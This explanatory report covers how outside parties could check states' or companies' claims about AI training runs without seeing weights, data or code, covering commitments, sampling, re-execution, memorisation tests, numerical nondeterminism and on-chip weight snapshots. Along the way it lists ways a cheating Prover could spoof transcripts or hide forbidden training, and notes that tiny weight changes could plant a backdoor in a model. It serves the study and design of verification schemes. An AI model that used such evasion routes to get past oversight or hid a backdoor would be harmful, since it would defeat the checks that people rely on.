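# Verifying Claims About AI Training Runs on Foreign Clusters Without Exposing Model Secrets

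## What has to be proved about a training run, and what must stay secret?

Verifying AI training means having an outside party check what a company or state claims about how it built an AI model. Researchers study it mainly with international agreements in mind. Two rival governments might agree that neither will train a model with more than a certain amount of computation, or that every very large model must pass tests for weapons-related abilities before its owner releases it widely. Each government would want evidence that the other is complying, but would not hand over its own models, data or code to provide it.

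Satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not what it computes. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, observed that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse take the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep to the peaceful use.

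### How a training run proceeds

A large language model consists of its weights, which are a long list of numbers, and its architecture, which is the fixed scheme for combining those numbers with an input text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random. The training software splits the training text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and groups them into batches. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions, measure how far they are from the actual text, and calculate the gradient, which indicates how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error. The software then adjusts the weights accordingly. This completes one gradient step, and the software moves on to the next batch.

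How far each weight moves depends on the optimiser, the rule for turning gradients into changes. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages of past gradients for every weight, and these averages make up the optimiser state. The developers also choose hyperparameters, settings such as batch size and step length, and a random seed that fixes the starting weights. At intervals the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimiser state, so that the run can resume after a failure. Checkpoints are also useful for checking the run, because two neighbouring checkpoints and the batches between them define a piece of work that somebody else can repeat.

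*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how a team in Japan trained two models, the denser with 8.6 billion weights, on about 12 trillion tokens each. With batches of four million tokens (a round figure for illustration, not the team's own), that comes to three million gradient steps. The first 6.3 trillion tokens came from one collection of text, and the next 4.2 trillion came from a version with more mathematics and code that the team had prepared while training was under way. Another 0.8 trillion was meant to improve question answering, and the last 0.4 trillion to extend the length of text the models can handle from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The team then trained the models further on example answers and preferences. An honest declaration of such a run would therefore have to record the changes made along the way, not just a single recipe.

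The largest models do not fit on one chip. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, ran an internal NVIDIA model with two trillion weights on 12,288 chips. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone fill four terabytes. Each chip keeps a slice of the weights, or shard. In one common arrangement, it collects the missing slices from other chips just before it needs them, then frees the memory. An inspector who could read a single chip would find a fragment of the model, current as of the last gradient step and of little use by itself.

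### The two sides and the four things to establish

The literature on AI agreements takes its names for the two parties from computer security. The Prover runs the cluster and makes a claim about it, and the Verifier checks the claim. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that in an international agreement the Prover could be a government, which would answer for the companies on its territory. The Verifier could be a rival government or a third party modelled on the IAEA.

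Shavit assumes that the cheat is a "covert adversary", as do Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A covert adversary breaks the rules when it would benefit, but only if it can still look compliant. This assumption excludes a state that openly refuses to take part, because refusal would itself point to guilt, as it does in a financial audit. It also means that the Verifier does not need certainty, because a high enough chance of exposure will deter a Prover who cares about looking compliant. Baker and colleagues mention 90 per cent confidence as a level that a Verifier might find sufficient.

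Baker and colleagues break the Verifier's task into four subgoals:

- 1.A: The Prover did the declared work as declared. A cheat might pass off a model trained on weapons data as one trained on web pages.
- 1.B: The declared work has the properties that the rules require. A Prover might describe a run truthfully and hope nobody notices that it lacked an approval.
- 2.A: The known clusters did no other large-scale work.
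- 2.B: The Prover has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place, unless small violations of several subgoals add up to a large one. A rational cheat will look for the subgoal with the weakest checks, so the whole arrangement catches violations about as often as those checks do. Finding hidden clusters is a separate problem from checking secret records, and designers of schemes for declared clusters mostly assume that others have solved it by tracking chips from the factory onward. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) counts such tracking among the mechanisms that verify and enforce international AI agreements. The schemes that follow therefore address only the first three subgoals.

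Showing that a cluster did nothing else differs from the other two because it means proving an absence. Harack and colleagues note that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to prove that it lacks one. With AI, the task is easier because a known set of chips can do only so much computing in a month. The more of that total the Prover accounts for, the less could have been used for anything undeclared.

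Shavit lists the properties that rules might require: the total amount of computation, the content of the training data, the hyperparameters (for instance the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts), and the finished model's results on agreed tests. All this applies to large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips used over several months. This limit means their methods could support a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but not necessarily one about all of it, since a violation confined to a small part of the data might need very little computation.

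### What the Prover cannot afford to show

The weights are the most obvious secret, since anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for the training. The training code is nearly as sensitive because it contains the architecture, optimiser and hyperparameters, which a rival could use for its own models. Training data may include personal information and material the developer wants to keep from competitors. A cluster that also serves customers handles their prompts and the model's answers, which may be state secrets if the customer is an army or an intelligence service.

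The LLM-jp-4 team avoided the problem by giving up secrecy. It used only data, models and software that outsiders can obtain or rebuild, and it published the process so that third parties could reproduce it. Liu and colleagues note that many developers of the most advanced models do not disclose such information.

Arms control negotiators have faced the same conflict, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Evidence of compliance tends to reveal other information that a rival can exploit. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspections would have given foreigners a view of the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. A method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else would avoid the tradeoff.

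How sensitive a fact is depends on who owns the cluster. Baker and colleagues consider the location and ownership of data centres less sensitive than what runs in them, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues expect more resistance from armed forces that come to see AI chips as a crucial part of their strength. These views are compatible if the first applies to commercial sites and the second to military ones.

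The Prover also worries that the checking equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. A device on every cable, or special firmware in every chip, would give a spy excellent access. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore require that their device send the Verifier only short fingerprints of the data, and that the Prover be able to confirm this. Some proposed hardware would block forbidden work as well as report it, and a rival might use it to stop a data centre in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action of this kind.

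### Why a foreign cluster is harder than a domestic audit

A government auditing a domestic company can demand records and punish violations under civil and criminal law, but it has no such powers abroad. A foreign party being audited may also have professional hackers and be willing to attack the hardware, the software or the supply chain. A state, unlike a single company, can also order several firms to lend a few chips each to a secret run, so that no firm's share looks suspicious. Shavit raises this possibility and suggests that an international Verifier may have to treat all the Provers' chips as one stockpile.

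The cluster is also on the Prover's soil, and the Prover's technicians can open the machines whenever they like. Many AI chips can produce a signed statement of the software they are running (attestation), but according to Shavit, hardware specialists generally accept that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat this mechanism. Shavit hopes that later inspections could still detect most such attacks from the damage they do to the chip.

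The origin of the chips adds to the suspicion. Suppose a Chinese cluster uses American-designed chips and the United States is the Verifier. The Prover must wonder whether the chips contain hidden functions that serve the United States. If the chips are Chinese instead, the Verifier must wonder whether the chipmaker has built in a way to switch off the logging. Neither side can settle the matter by examining a finished chip. Harack and colleagues judge it infeasible to verify the entire structure of a leading-edge chip, except perhaps by methods that destroy it, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

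This kind of distrust can make an agreement fail even if nobody cheats. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that a high perceived chance of subversion could undermine mutual verification. States might then fall back on full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, on switching off the chips and letting the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Full visibility would expose the secrets, and switching off the chips would make the cluster unusable.

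### Committing to records without showing them

Almost every scheme relies on hash functions, which ease the conflict between proof and secrecy a little. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one digit in a four-terabyte checkpoint gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. A Prover who sends the Verifier the hash of a checkpoint discloses nothing useful about the weights, yet cannot later substitute another checkpoint. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

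However, a hash hides a value only if nobody can guess it. A Verifier who suspects that the learning rate was 0.0003 can hash that number and compare the result with the Prover's hash. So the Prover adds a long random number to any short entry before hashing it, and reveals the random number only when opening the entry.

A training run produces many records, and the Verifier will want to inspect a few of them without receiving the rest. A Merkle tree makes this possible. Suppose the Prover has four checkpoints, A, B, C and D, and hashes each one with a hash function h. The Prover joins h(A) and h(B) and hashes the pair to get P, does the same with h(C) and h(D) to get Q, then hashes P and Q together to get the root. The Prover sends only the root to the Verifier. To reveal C later, the Prover supplies C, h(D) and P. The Verifier hashes C, combines the result with h(D) to get Q, combines P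 with Q, and compares the outcome with the root received earlier. If anyone has altered C since then, the two will not match. The Verifier never receives A, B or D, only hashes computed from them. In a tree of a million records, revealing one takes 20 accompanying hashes, or 640 bytes.

The Prover has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the Verifier will pick, since otherwise it could put only those in order. But a commitment to a false record is still a valid commitment. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol for checking the use of a model rather than its training. The Prover commits to the weights and to the intermediate values of a computation, and the Verifier follows a random path back from an output, checking at each point that the values agree with one another. The protocol assumes that the commitment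 to the weights is correct, but not that the intermediate values are, because a cheating Prover may have invented them. Something beyond the commitment has to connect a record to what the chips did. For training, the usual candidate is the training transcript, the full record of settings, data and checkpoints, parts of which a checker can run again.

Opening C also reveals it to whoever does the checking, so Shavit proposes opening it only inside a trusted cluster, a small, isolated set of chips that both sides accept.

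### How many records to check

Checking everything would cost too much, so the Verifier samples. Let p be the fraction of records that are false. One record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p. If the Verifier draws k records independently, the probability that all of them are sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of hitting at least one false record is what remains:

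$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Cankaya and colleagues calculate this for records of the data that enter and leave a cluster. If one record in a thousand is false (p = 0.001) and the Verifier makes 3,200 checks, the probability of missing every false record is 0.999 to the power 3,200, or about 0.041. The Verifier therefore finds at least one false record with a probability of about 96 per cent. This probability does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million, and sampling remains practical on very large clusters.

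The result depends on the checker recognising every false record it examines. If a skilled forgery passes half the time, the effective p is halved and the probability of detection falls from 96 to about 80 per cent. Random checks are also much better at exposing large frauds than small ones. If only one record in a million is false, 3,200 checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of including a false one. In the illustrative run of three million gradient steps, with one record per step, one false record in a thousand still means 3,000 steps and 12 billion tokens. A Prover who wanted to secretly train the model in a narrow, forbidden speciality might need fewer steps than that.

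Four questions apply to every scheme built from these parts. Does the Verifier learn only whether the claim passed, or also the size of the model and other facts that a rival could use? Must both sides trust a chip, a building, a piece of mathematics or a team of inspectors? Which false claim would still pass? How many chips, how much storage and how many years of engineering does the scheme need, and how much does it slow training? Shavit expects Provers to accept an overhead of 1 per cent on their training costs far more readily than one of 20 per cent, and takes the history of arms control as a warning that the strictest measures may make states less likely to comply.

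## How can a training log be checked without repeating the whole run?

The most direct way to test a sampled training record is to load a checkpoint, rerun the recorded program on the recorded batches, and see whether this reproduces the next checkpoint. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this idea in *Proof-of-Learning*, though they had smaller disputes in mind than those between states. A company whose model had leaked could use the protocol to show a court that it had trained the model. A developer who outsourced training to strangers' computers could use it to check whether the strangers had done the work.

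### Re-running a sample of the steps

The protocol of Jia and colleagues runs as follows:

1. While training, the Prover saves a checkpoint every k gradient steps. It also records which training examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the hyperparameters.
2. The Prover encrypts this log so that only the Verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a date. Nobody else can then copy the log and claim to have had it first.
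3. The Verifier examines the starting weights. They must either look like random draws from the distribution that the Prover declared, or come from an earlier model that has a proof of its own.
4. The Verifier picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, k steps apart, and asks for the data that the Prover used between them. The hashes show whether the Prover has changed the data since.
5. For each pair, the Verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, $W_t$, and repeats the k steps. This gives a new set of weights, $W'_{t+k}$.
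6. The Verifier accepts the segment if the new weights lie close enough to the ones in the log:

$$\lVert W'_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\rVert<\varepsilon$$

The distance is Euclidean, with one dimension for each weight. The threshold ε must be above zero because two runs of the same program usually produce slightly different weights, even without tampering.

The Verifier saves work by repeating only the segments it picked. In the illustrative run of three million steps, a Prover who saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps creates 3,000 segments, and re-running 30 of them takes 1 per cent of the original computation. That may be too few, because if a cheating Prover confined its forbidden training to 1 per cent of the segments, 30 random draws would have only a 26 per cent chance of hitting one. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes about 300 draws, or 10 per cent of the original computation.

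Shorter segments take less computation to check. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, 300 segments make up 1 per cent of the run, and checking them gives the same chance of detection as checking 300 longer ones. However, the Prover must store more checkpoints. For a model with 8.6 billion weights, at 12 bytes for each weight and its optimiser state, one checkpoint takes about 100 gigabytes, so 3,000 checkpoints take 300 terabytes and 30,000 take three petabytes.

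In Jia and colleagues' method, the Verifier chooses segments by a fixed rule rather than at random. For each epoch (one full pass through the training data), it re-runs the segments in which the weights moved the most. They reason that honest training mostly moves in small steps, and that a forger's errors would be easiest to see in the large ones. This saves computation, but the detection formula for random draws does not apply to a fixed rule that the Prover can read in advance.

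To re-run a segment, the Verifier must also see its data. If the Prover reshuffles the data every epoch and the Verifier repeats a fraction $q$ of the steps in each of $E$ epochs, the Verifier will see about $1-(1-q)^E$ of the dataset. For an image model that trains for 200 epochs, a 1 per cent sample exposes 87 per cent of the images. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once, so the exposure stays close to the share that the Verifier sampled.

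Jia and colleagues tested the protocol on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 small images. They measured errors against the distance between two models trained independently, from different starting weights and with different batches. When they repeated the ResNet-20 run one step at a time, resetting to the logged weights after each step, the error was about a thousandth of that distance. When they repeated the whole run without resetting, from the same start and with the same batches, the error was 0.96 of that distance, so the result was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. On ordinary hardware, a Verifier that could afford to repeat an entire run would therefore learn little by comparing the final weights. It needs to repeat short segments to get an accurate comparison, and doing so also costs less.

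Their statistical test of the starting weights was also sensitive. It detected that the weights were no longer a random draw after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and after a single step for ResNet-50, when both models still classified pictures barely better than chance.

The scheme's security rested on Jia and colleagues' argument that forging a training history from the finished weights alone would take at least as much computation as honest training. Other researchers later spoofed proof-of-learning with little computation, and a team that included several of its inventors concluded that whether it can be made provably robust depends on open problems in learning theory.

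### When the Prover holds the true transcript

In an ownership dispute, the forger is an outsider who has the finished model but not its history, and who gains nothing from a forgery that costs more than training. A state hiding a forbidden run is in a much stronger position because it did the training itself, so it has the true transcript and can alter it selectively. It may also be willing to pay for one or more extra runs to produce a clean record. Shavit therefore defined a stricter problem, called proof of training transcript.

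A protocol for proving a transcript (the settings, the batches in order and the checkpoints) consists of a reporting procedure that the Prover follows during training and a verification procedure that the Verifier applies afterwards. It has to meet these conditions:

- The Verifier accepts a true transcript with a probability above $1-\delta_1$, where $\delta_1$ is small.
- Verification takes at most J units of computing time.
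- No method that takes less than F units can turn the true transcript into a spoofed one that the Verifier accepts with a probability above $1-\delta_2$.

A transcript counts as spoofed only if its data differ from the real data by at least $\delta_3$ insertions or deletions, or if its settings differ by at least $\delta_4$ on some agreed measure. The Verifier wants J to be a small fraction of the original computation and F to be many times larger than the original computation, whereas proof-of-learning required only that forging take as much computation as training.

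The strength of this guarantee depends on $\delta_2$, which Shavit does not specify. If it is 0.1, the definition excludes only forgeries that pass more than nine times in ten. It would still allow a forgery that passes half the time, and a government that expected only one inspection might well take that chance.

Shavit did not find a method that is both efficient and hard to spoof, and judged that such methods might be a long way off. Some precautions are still possible. Shavit proposes requiring the Prover to generate its starting weights from a short seed with a public algorithm, so that the Verifier can regenerate them and compare. This addresses two kinds of false report. In the cruder one, the Prover claims that the finished weights were the random starting point and that no training took place. In the other, the Prover reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where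 the last one ended, which could keep every declared run below a limit on computation.

The Prover could also commit to its settings and batches before training begins. It does not yet know what weights will result, so it cannot tailor a false dataset to fit them. This works for text collected in advance, but Shavit saw no obvious way to extend it to reinforcement learning in which the model generates much of its own data during training.

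Verifiers could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. Provers who must commit to a transcript without knowing the tests might be deterred from forging one. However, Provers will also want to know exactly what any checking software does with their weights and data, and the more they learn about the software, the fewer tests remain secret.

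### Tying the run to its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, studied a narrower version of the problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. The Prover has to show which data produced a set of weights, and the Verifier must reject a false dataset with high probability, even if the Prover uses as much computation as it realistically can. They assumed that the Verifier may see the data, weights and code and will keep them safe. Rival states would have to run the same tests on a trusted cluster.

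Their first tool ties the random seed to the dataset. A Prover who could freely choose its starting weights and the order of its data might find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same model. Choi and colleagues remove that freedom. The Prover hashes every item of training data, joins the hashes, adds a short number of its own choice and hashes the whole string again:

$$s=H\big(H(d_1)\,H(d_2)\cdots H(d_a)\,s_{\text{rand}}\big)$$

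Here H is the hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the data items, and $s_{\text{rand}}$ is a number the Prover chooses, so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. The result, s, determines the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Suppose the Prover trains on a manual for making weapons and later wants to replace it in the log with a cookery book. The replacement changes s, so the Prover would also have to log different starting weights and a completely different batch order.

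This requires the Prover to have its dataset ready at the start, but the LLM-jp-4 team, for example, did not have theirs ready. In such cases, Choi and colleagues let the Prover compute a new seed for each new dataset, as long as each dataset is large enough that nobody could find a convenient order by trial and error.

The second tool relies on a habit of neural networks. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage a little better than it predicts comparable text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as the average loss (prediction error) on held-out text minus the loss on the passage d:

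$$M(d,W)=\text{average held-out loss}-\text{loss on }d$$

Researchers have found that a model's memorisation of a training passage peaks at the first checkpoint after the passage appears and then fades. If the log lists a passage between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, its memorisation should jump at the fifth. A checkpoint fabricated by the Prover will probably not show jumps that match the log. The Verifier only has to run the model on a sample of passages, which takes much less computation than training it.

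The Verifier can also use memorisation to detect data that the Prover claims to have used but skipped. It measures how much memorisation of each sampled passage rises over a segment, does the same for held-out text, and sets a threshold at the 10th percentile of the held-out values. Passages that the model trained on rarely fall below this threshold, while skipped passages fall below it about as often as held-out text does. If 3 per cent of the claimed passages fall below it, compared with 10 per cent of the held-out ones, the Prover can have skipped at most about 30 per cent of the segment.

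Choi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also examined the Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and one billion weights, whose makers had published the exact order of the training data. The memorisation peak appeared in both families and was stronger in the larger models.

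The researchers simulated skipped data by leaving out 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment, then tested 1 per cent of the passages. Across 20 random seeds, the test consistently separated honest segments from those with even small omissions. They report the results as plots and give no single detection rate. The test gives only an upper bound on how much data is missing, so it can flag a segment, but confirming fraud requires re-execution.

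Added data are harder to detect, because the Verifier cannot test whether the model has memorised text that the Verifier doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment, the memorisation test did not detect it, but re-executing the segment did. In one trial they enlarged the segment by 50 per cent with web text, and in another by 5 per cent with program code, which came to about 25 million tokens, or less than 0.3 per cent of the whole run. In both cases the repeated segment ended visibly further from the logged checkpoint than honest repetitions did. The weights had also moved an unusual distance during that segment, so a Verifier would have known which segment to repeat.

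The tests that do not involve re-execution cost 1.3 per cent of the original training computation, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it. They also caught the published attacks on proof-of-learning that Choi and colleagues tried. Several others would get through:

- A modest amount of extra data in a small number of segments leaves too faint a trace to point the Verifier to the right place.
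- Very small changes to the weights could insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.
- Misreported hyperparameters might mask suspicious movements of the weights.
- Combinations of attacks might defeat tests that catch each attack separately.

The first of these matters most for a treaty on dangerous abilities, because developers often put their specialised data into the last part of training, as the LLM-jp-4 team did with its question-answering data. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation seems weaker near the end, when the optimiser takes smaller steps. The models they tested are also tiny by current standards. The NVIDIA model with two trillion weights is some 16,000 times larger than their GPT-2. The trend with size is encouraging, but applying it at that scale would be extrapolation.

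Choi and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the computation the Verifier needs for re-execution. The Verifier picks a segment and asks the Prover to repeat it on the Prover's own cluster, this time saving checkpoints at much shorter intervals. The Verifier then picks one of these shorter segments and asks again, until a segment is small enough for the Verifier to repeat on its own hardware.

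### Why two honest runs differ

Checking a training log is harder because a computer that repeats a calculation doesn't always get the same answer. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the numbers 100,000,000, 0.000001 and −100,000,000. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding the first two gives 100,000,000 because the millionth is rounded off. Adding the third then gives zero. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel out, and adding the millionth gives the correct answer, 0.000001.

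A gradient is a sum of many such numbers. The chip splits the work among hundreds of small processors, and the fastest method lets each one add its share to the total as soon as it finishes. Which processor finishes first depends on tiny delays in fetching data from memory, so the order of addition varies from run to run. Baker and colleagues cite an engineer, then at Google, who explained that GPUs perform better when programmers don't fix the order.

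The differences are tiny at first, but they accumulate because each gradient step starts from the weights the last one produced. They are harder to avoid between different types of chip, which divide the same calculation into different pieces. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and random seed, and the models still diverged even with the software's deterministic settings switched on.

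### Tolerating the difference or recording it

Proof-of-learning uses the threshold ε to tolerate the difference. According to Jia and colleagues, the right value depends on the hardware, the model's architecture, the dataset, the hyperparameters and the number of steps between checkpoints, so the parties would have to calibrate it for each run. They suggest that the law might prescribe an acceptable range. Two rival governments would find this awkward to negotiate. If ε is too small, the Verifier accuses an honest Prover of cheating, and if it is too large, the Prover can alter the weights without being caught. Srivastava and colleagues therefore consider protocols that compare weights in this way unreliable.

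Their alternative is to record how the Prover rounded. Both the Prover and the checker calculate with more digits than the model needs, then round each intermediate result to the shorter format. This usually removes the differences between their results, which are in the last few digits. It can fail when a result is close to the point where rounding switches from down to up. For example, if both machines round to whole numbers and the Prover gets 2.4999 while the checker gets 2.5001, they round to 2 and 3, and their later calculations diverge. If the Prover logged that it rounded this result down, the checker can round down too, and their calculations continue to match.

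Always copying the direction in which the Prover rounded would create new errors. If the Prover gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, a checker that gets 1.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 1. The Prover therefore logs the direction only when a result is far enough from the nearest rounded value, and the checker otherwise rounds as usual. This also shortens the log.

With this method, Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical results on all three types of GPU for ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and a GPT-2 model (117 million). Recording therefore suits a Prover and a Verifier who have different chips. However, the team calculated in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded to 32 bits, while large language models mostly train in 16 bits or fewer because AI chips are many times faster at low precision. At frontier scale, the extra digits would make training much slower.

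Once honest results match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. Srivastava and colleagues use this in what they call optimistic verification, in which everybody accepts the model unless an auditor objects. A doubtful auditor trains the model again from the start, following the Prover's rounding log, and builds a Merkle tree of its own checkpoints. If the two roots match, the Prover was honest. If they differ, the two sides search down the tree, halving the disputed stretch each round, until they find the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they differ. With 3,000 checkpoints, this takes 12 rounds. A judge then repeats only the segment between those two checkpoints to see which side is wrong, so an auditor cannot win by accusation alone. The auditor must still repeat the whole run, which requires a comparable cluster and full access to the data.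 A Verifier that wants to repeat only a sample could still use the rounding log.

### Removing the difference

The Prover can instead fix the order of every addition from the start. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1 on fully deterministic infrastructure, so at least one frontier developer has found this practical, though Google designs its own chips. On GPUs, the main obstacle is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the tokens before it, and especially its backward pass, which calculates the gradient. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has a deterministic mode that makes processors add their results in a fixed order, which leaves some of them idle while they wait. Qiang and colleagues report that this can reduce the speed of the backward pass by up to 37.9 per cent. They rearranged the work so that each processor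 tends to finish its piece when its result is due to be added, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. Even if the largest gain applied to the worst case, the backward pass would still be about a fifth slower than the non-deterministic version.

The slowdown is smaller when measured over a whole training step, since most of the step consists of other work. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proofs that would spare the Verifier from repeating any of the run. They trained a model with seven billion weights on eight H100 GPUs, with and without a fixed order. The fixed order lengthened each step by 1.6 per cent with 2,048-token sequences, 3.9 per cent with 4,096 and 8.2 per cent with 8,192. Attention takes a larger share of the time as the text gets longer, so a stage that trains a model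 on very long documents, like the 64,000-token stage of LLM-jp-4, would probably slow down more.

These measurements cover only one way of dividing a model among chips, in which each chip fetches the missing weights before it needs them. Larger runs often also use tensor parallelism, where several chips share a single matrix multiplication and add up their partial results at every layer. For large messages, the fast routine for adding these results inside a server is not deterministic, and the alternatives that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tried lost between 64 and 89 per cent of the communication speed. They estimate that the better alternative could add 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each step, but expect that running other calculations at the same time would hide much of the delay. They propose a custom routine to solve the problem, but nobody has written it yet.

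Other work from 2026 suggests that the slowdown depends largely on how many kinds of machine have to reproduce the result. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, when a company does it for a client. Its deterministic arithmetic made training steps 9 to 13 per cent slower, but it let an auditor repeat all 2,100 steps in the test and get exactly the same numbers. The models had 7 to 14 billion weights, and their accuracy barely changed.

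*OPEN-1B* (2026) went much further and made an entire pretraining run reproducible. The data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps are public, so anybody can repeat any step on a consumer GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. The run used special versions of the basic operations, and its matrix multiplications, which make up most of the computation, ran several times slower than usual. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it scores lower in tests. Few Provers would accept such losses in speed and performance for a frontier model.

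The easier option is for the Verifier to use the same type of chip as the Prover. Studies of inference, which means running a finished model, support this. In the tests for *EigenAI* (2026), two machines with H100 GPUs always produced identical outputs, with a 1.8 per cent loss of speed, while an A100 and an H100 did not match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that NVIDIA chips can reproduce an output exactly with no loss of speed, provided that the program avoids additions whose order can vary and that someone has recorded the chip type, the weights and how the model was split. Rounding can also serve as evidence, because changing the software or how the work is divided changes the last digits. But if the Prover trains on chips that only its own industry makes, the Verifier would have to get its checking hardware from the party it is checking.

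Exact repetition may also help with reinforcement learning. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, reduced the slowdown from deterministic inference from about 61 to 34 per cent, then worked with another project to make reinforcement learning fully reproducible. If a model gives the same answers every time, a checker can regenerate the attempts it learned from instead of taking them from the Prover's log. The Prover still could not commit to those attempts in advance, so the seed defence of Choi and colleagues does not apply.

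An exact match also eases the trade-off between checking and storage. The Prover can hash the weights after every step but keep full checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, and recreate the weights in between on request. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention this kind of replay as a way to open any part of a run to challenge. To check 300 random steps, the Verifier would repeat only those 300 of the three million. The Prover would repeat about 150,000, because it has to start from the last stored checkpoint each time, and would also have to compute the hashes.

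Even with exact arithmetic, a check can verify only what the log commits to. When *ReplayAudit* removed the record that identifies the original model, its check no longer detected whether the company had started from a different one. When it removed the link between each batch and the earlier commitment, the company could train on data it had never declared. Even a complete log describes a computation that could have run on any suitable machine, so a Prover might keep a flawless log of a permitted run on some of its chips while the others carried out a forbidden one.

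## Can weight snapshots tie the log to the chips that did the work?

The Verifier needs evidence from the chips themselves to find a forbidden run on chips that the log leaves out. Shavit proposed that every AI chip occasionally record the model weights held in its memory. Each record captures one training run at one moment, and the Prover must produce a training transcript that explains it.

### How a chip takes a snapshot

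The chip's firmware makes the recording. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a chip and starts before any program the user loads. Shavit's scheme works as follows:

1. At a random moment, the firmware interrupts the chip and briefly freezes its work.
2. It copies the weight shard in the chip's memory to the computer that hosts the chip. The Prover keeps the copy in its own storage.
3. It computes a hash of the shard and saves the hash in permanent memory on the chip, in a place that only the firmware can write to. The chip then resumes its work.
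4. Every so often, the Prover reports the hashes from its chips. With each one it sends hashes of the transcript of the run that produced the shard.
5. The Verifier picks some chips at random and inspects them to confirm that the reported hashes are the ones on the chips.
6. The Prover opens the shard and part of the transcript inside a trusted cluster. The cluster confirms that the shard has the recorded hash, repeats the training from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, and compares the result with the shard.

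In the last step, the stored shard must match its hash exactly, because it is a copy of a file nobody should have changed. The repeated training only has to match within a threshold, like the one in proof-of-learning, unless both sides have removed the rounding differences between their machines.

The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it and restore the real ones afterwards. The firmware therefore takes a snapshot with the same tiny probability at every tick of the chip's clock. A chip that took one a second ago is as likely as any other to take one now, so the Prover can't safely swap weights even right after a snapshot.

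Snapshots slow training because the chips in a large run work in step, so freezing one may make all the others wait. Suppose each chip takes one snapshot every ten days on average and each snapshot takes one second (an illustrative figure). A run on 4,000 chips would stop 400 times a day and lose less than seven minutes. A run on 100,000 chips would stop 10,000 times a day and lose about a tenth of its time, which few Provers would accept. Shavit recommends taking snapshots as rarely as the inspections allow.

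### Why one shard can identify a run

A shard contains millions or billions of numbers. If the NVIDIA model with two trillion weights were split evenly over its 12,288 chips, each chip would hold about 160 million weights. Shavit points out that even if every weight were rounded to a single bit, there would be far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible shards, so two different runs will not produce the same shard by chance.

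The settings, random seed and data order almost completely determine the weights. The gradient for each weight also depends on weights held by other chips, so even a small fragment reflects the whole run. The Verifier can therefore test whether a given transcript leads to the shard it found.

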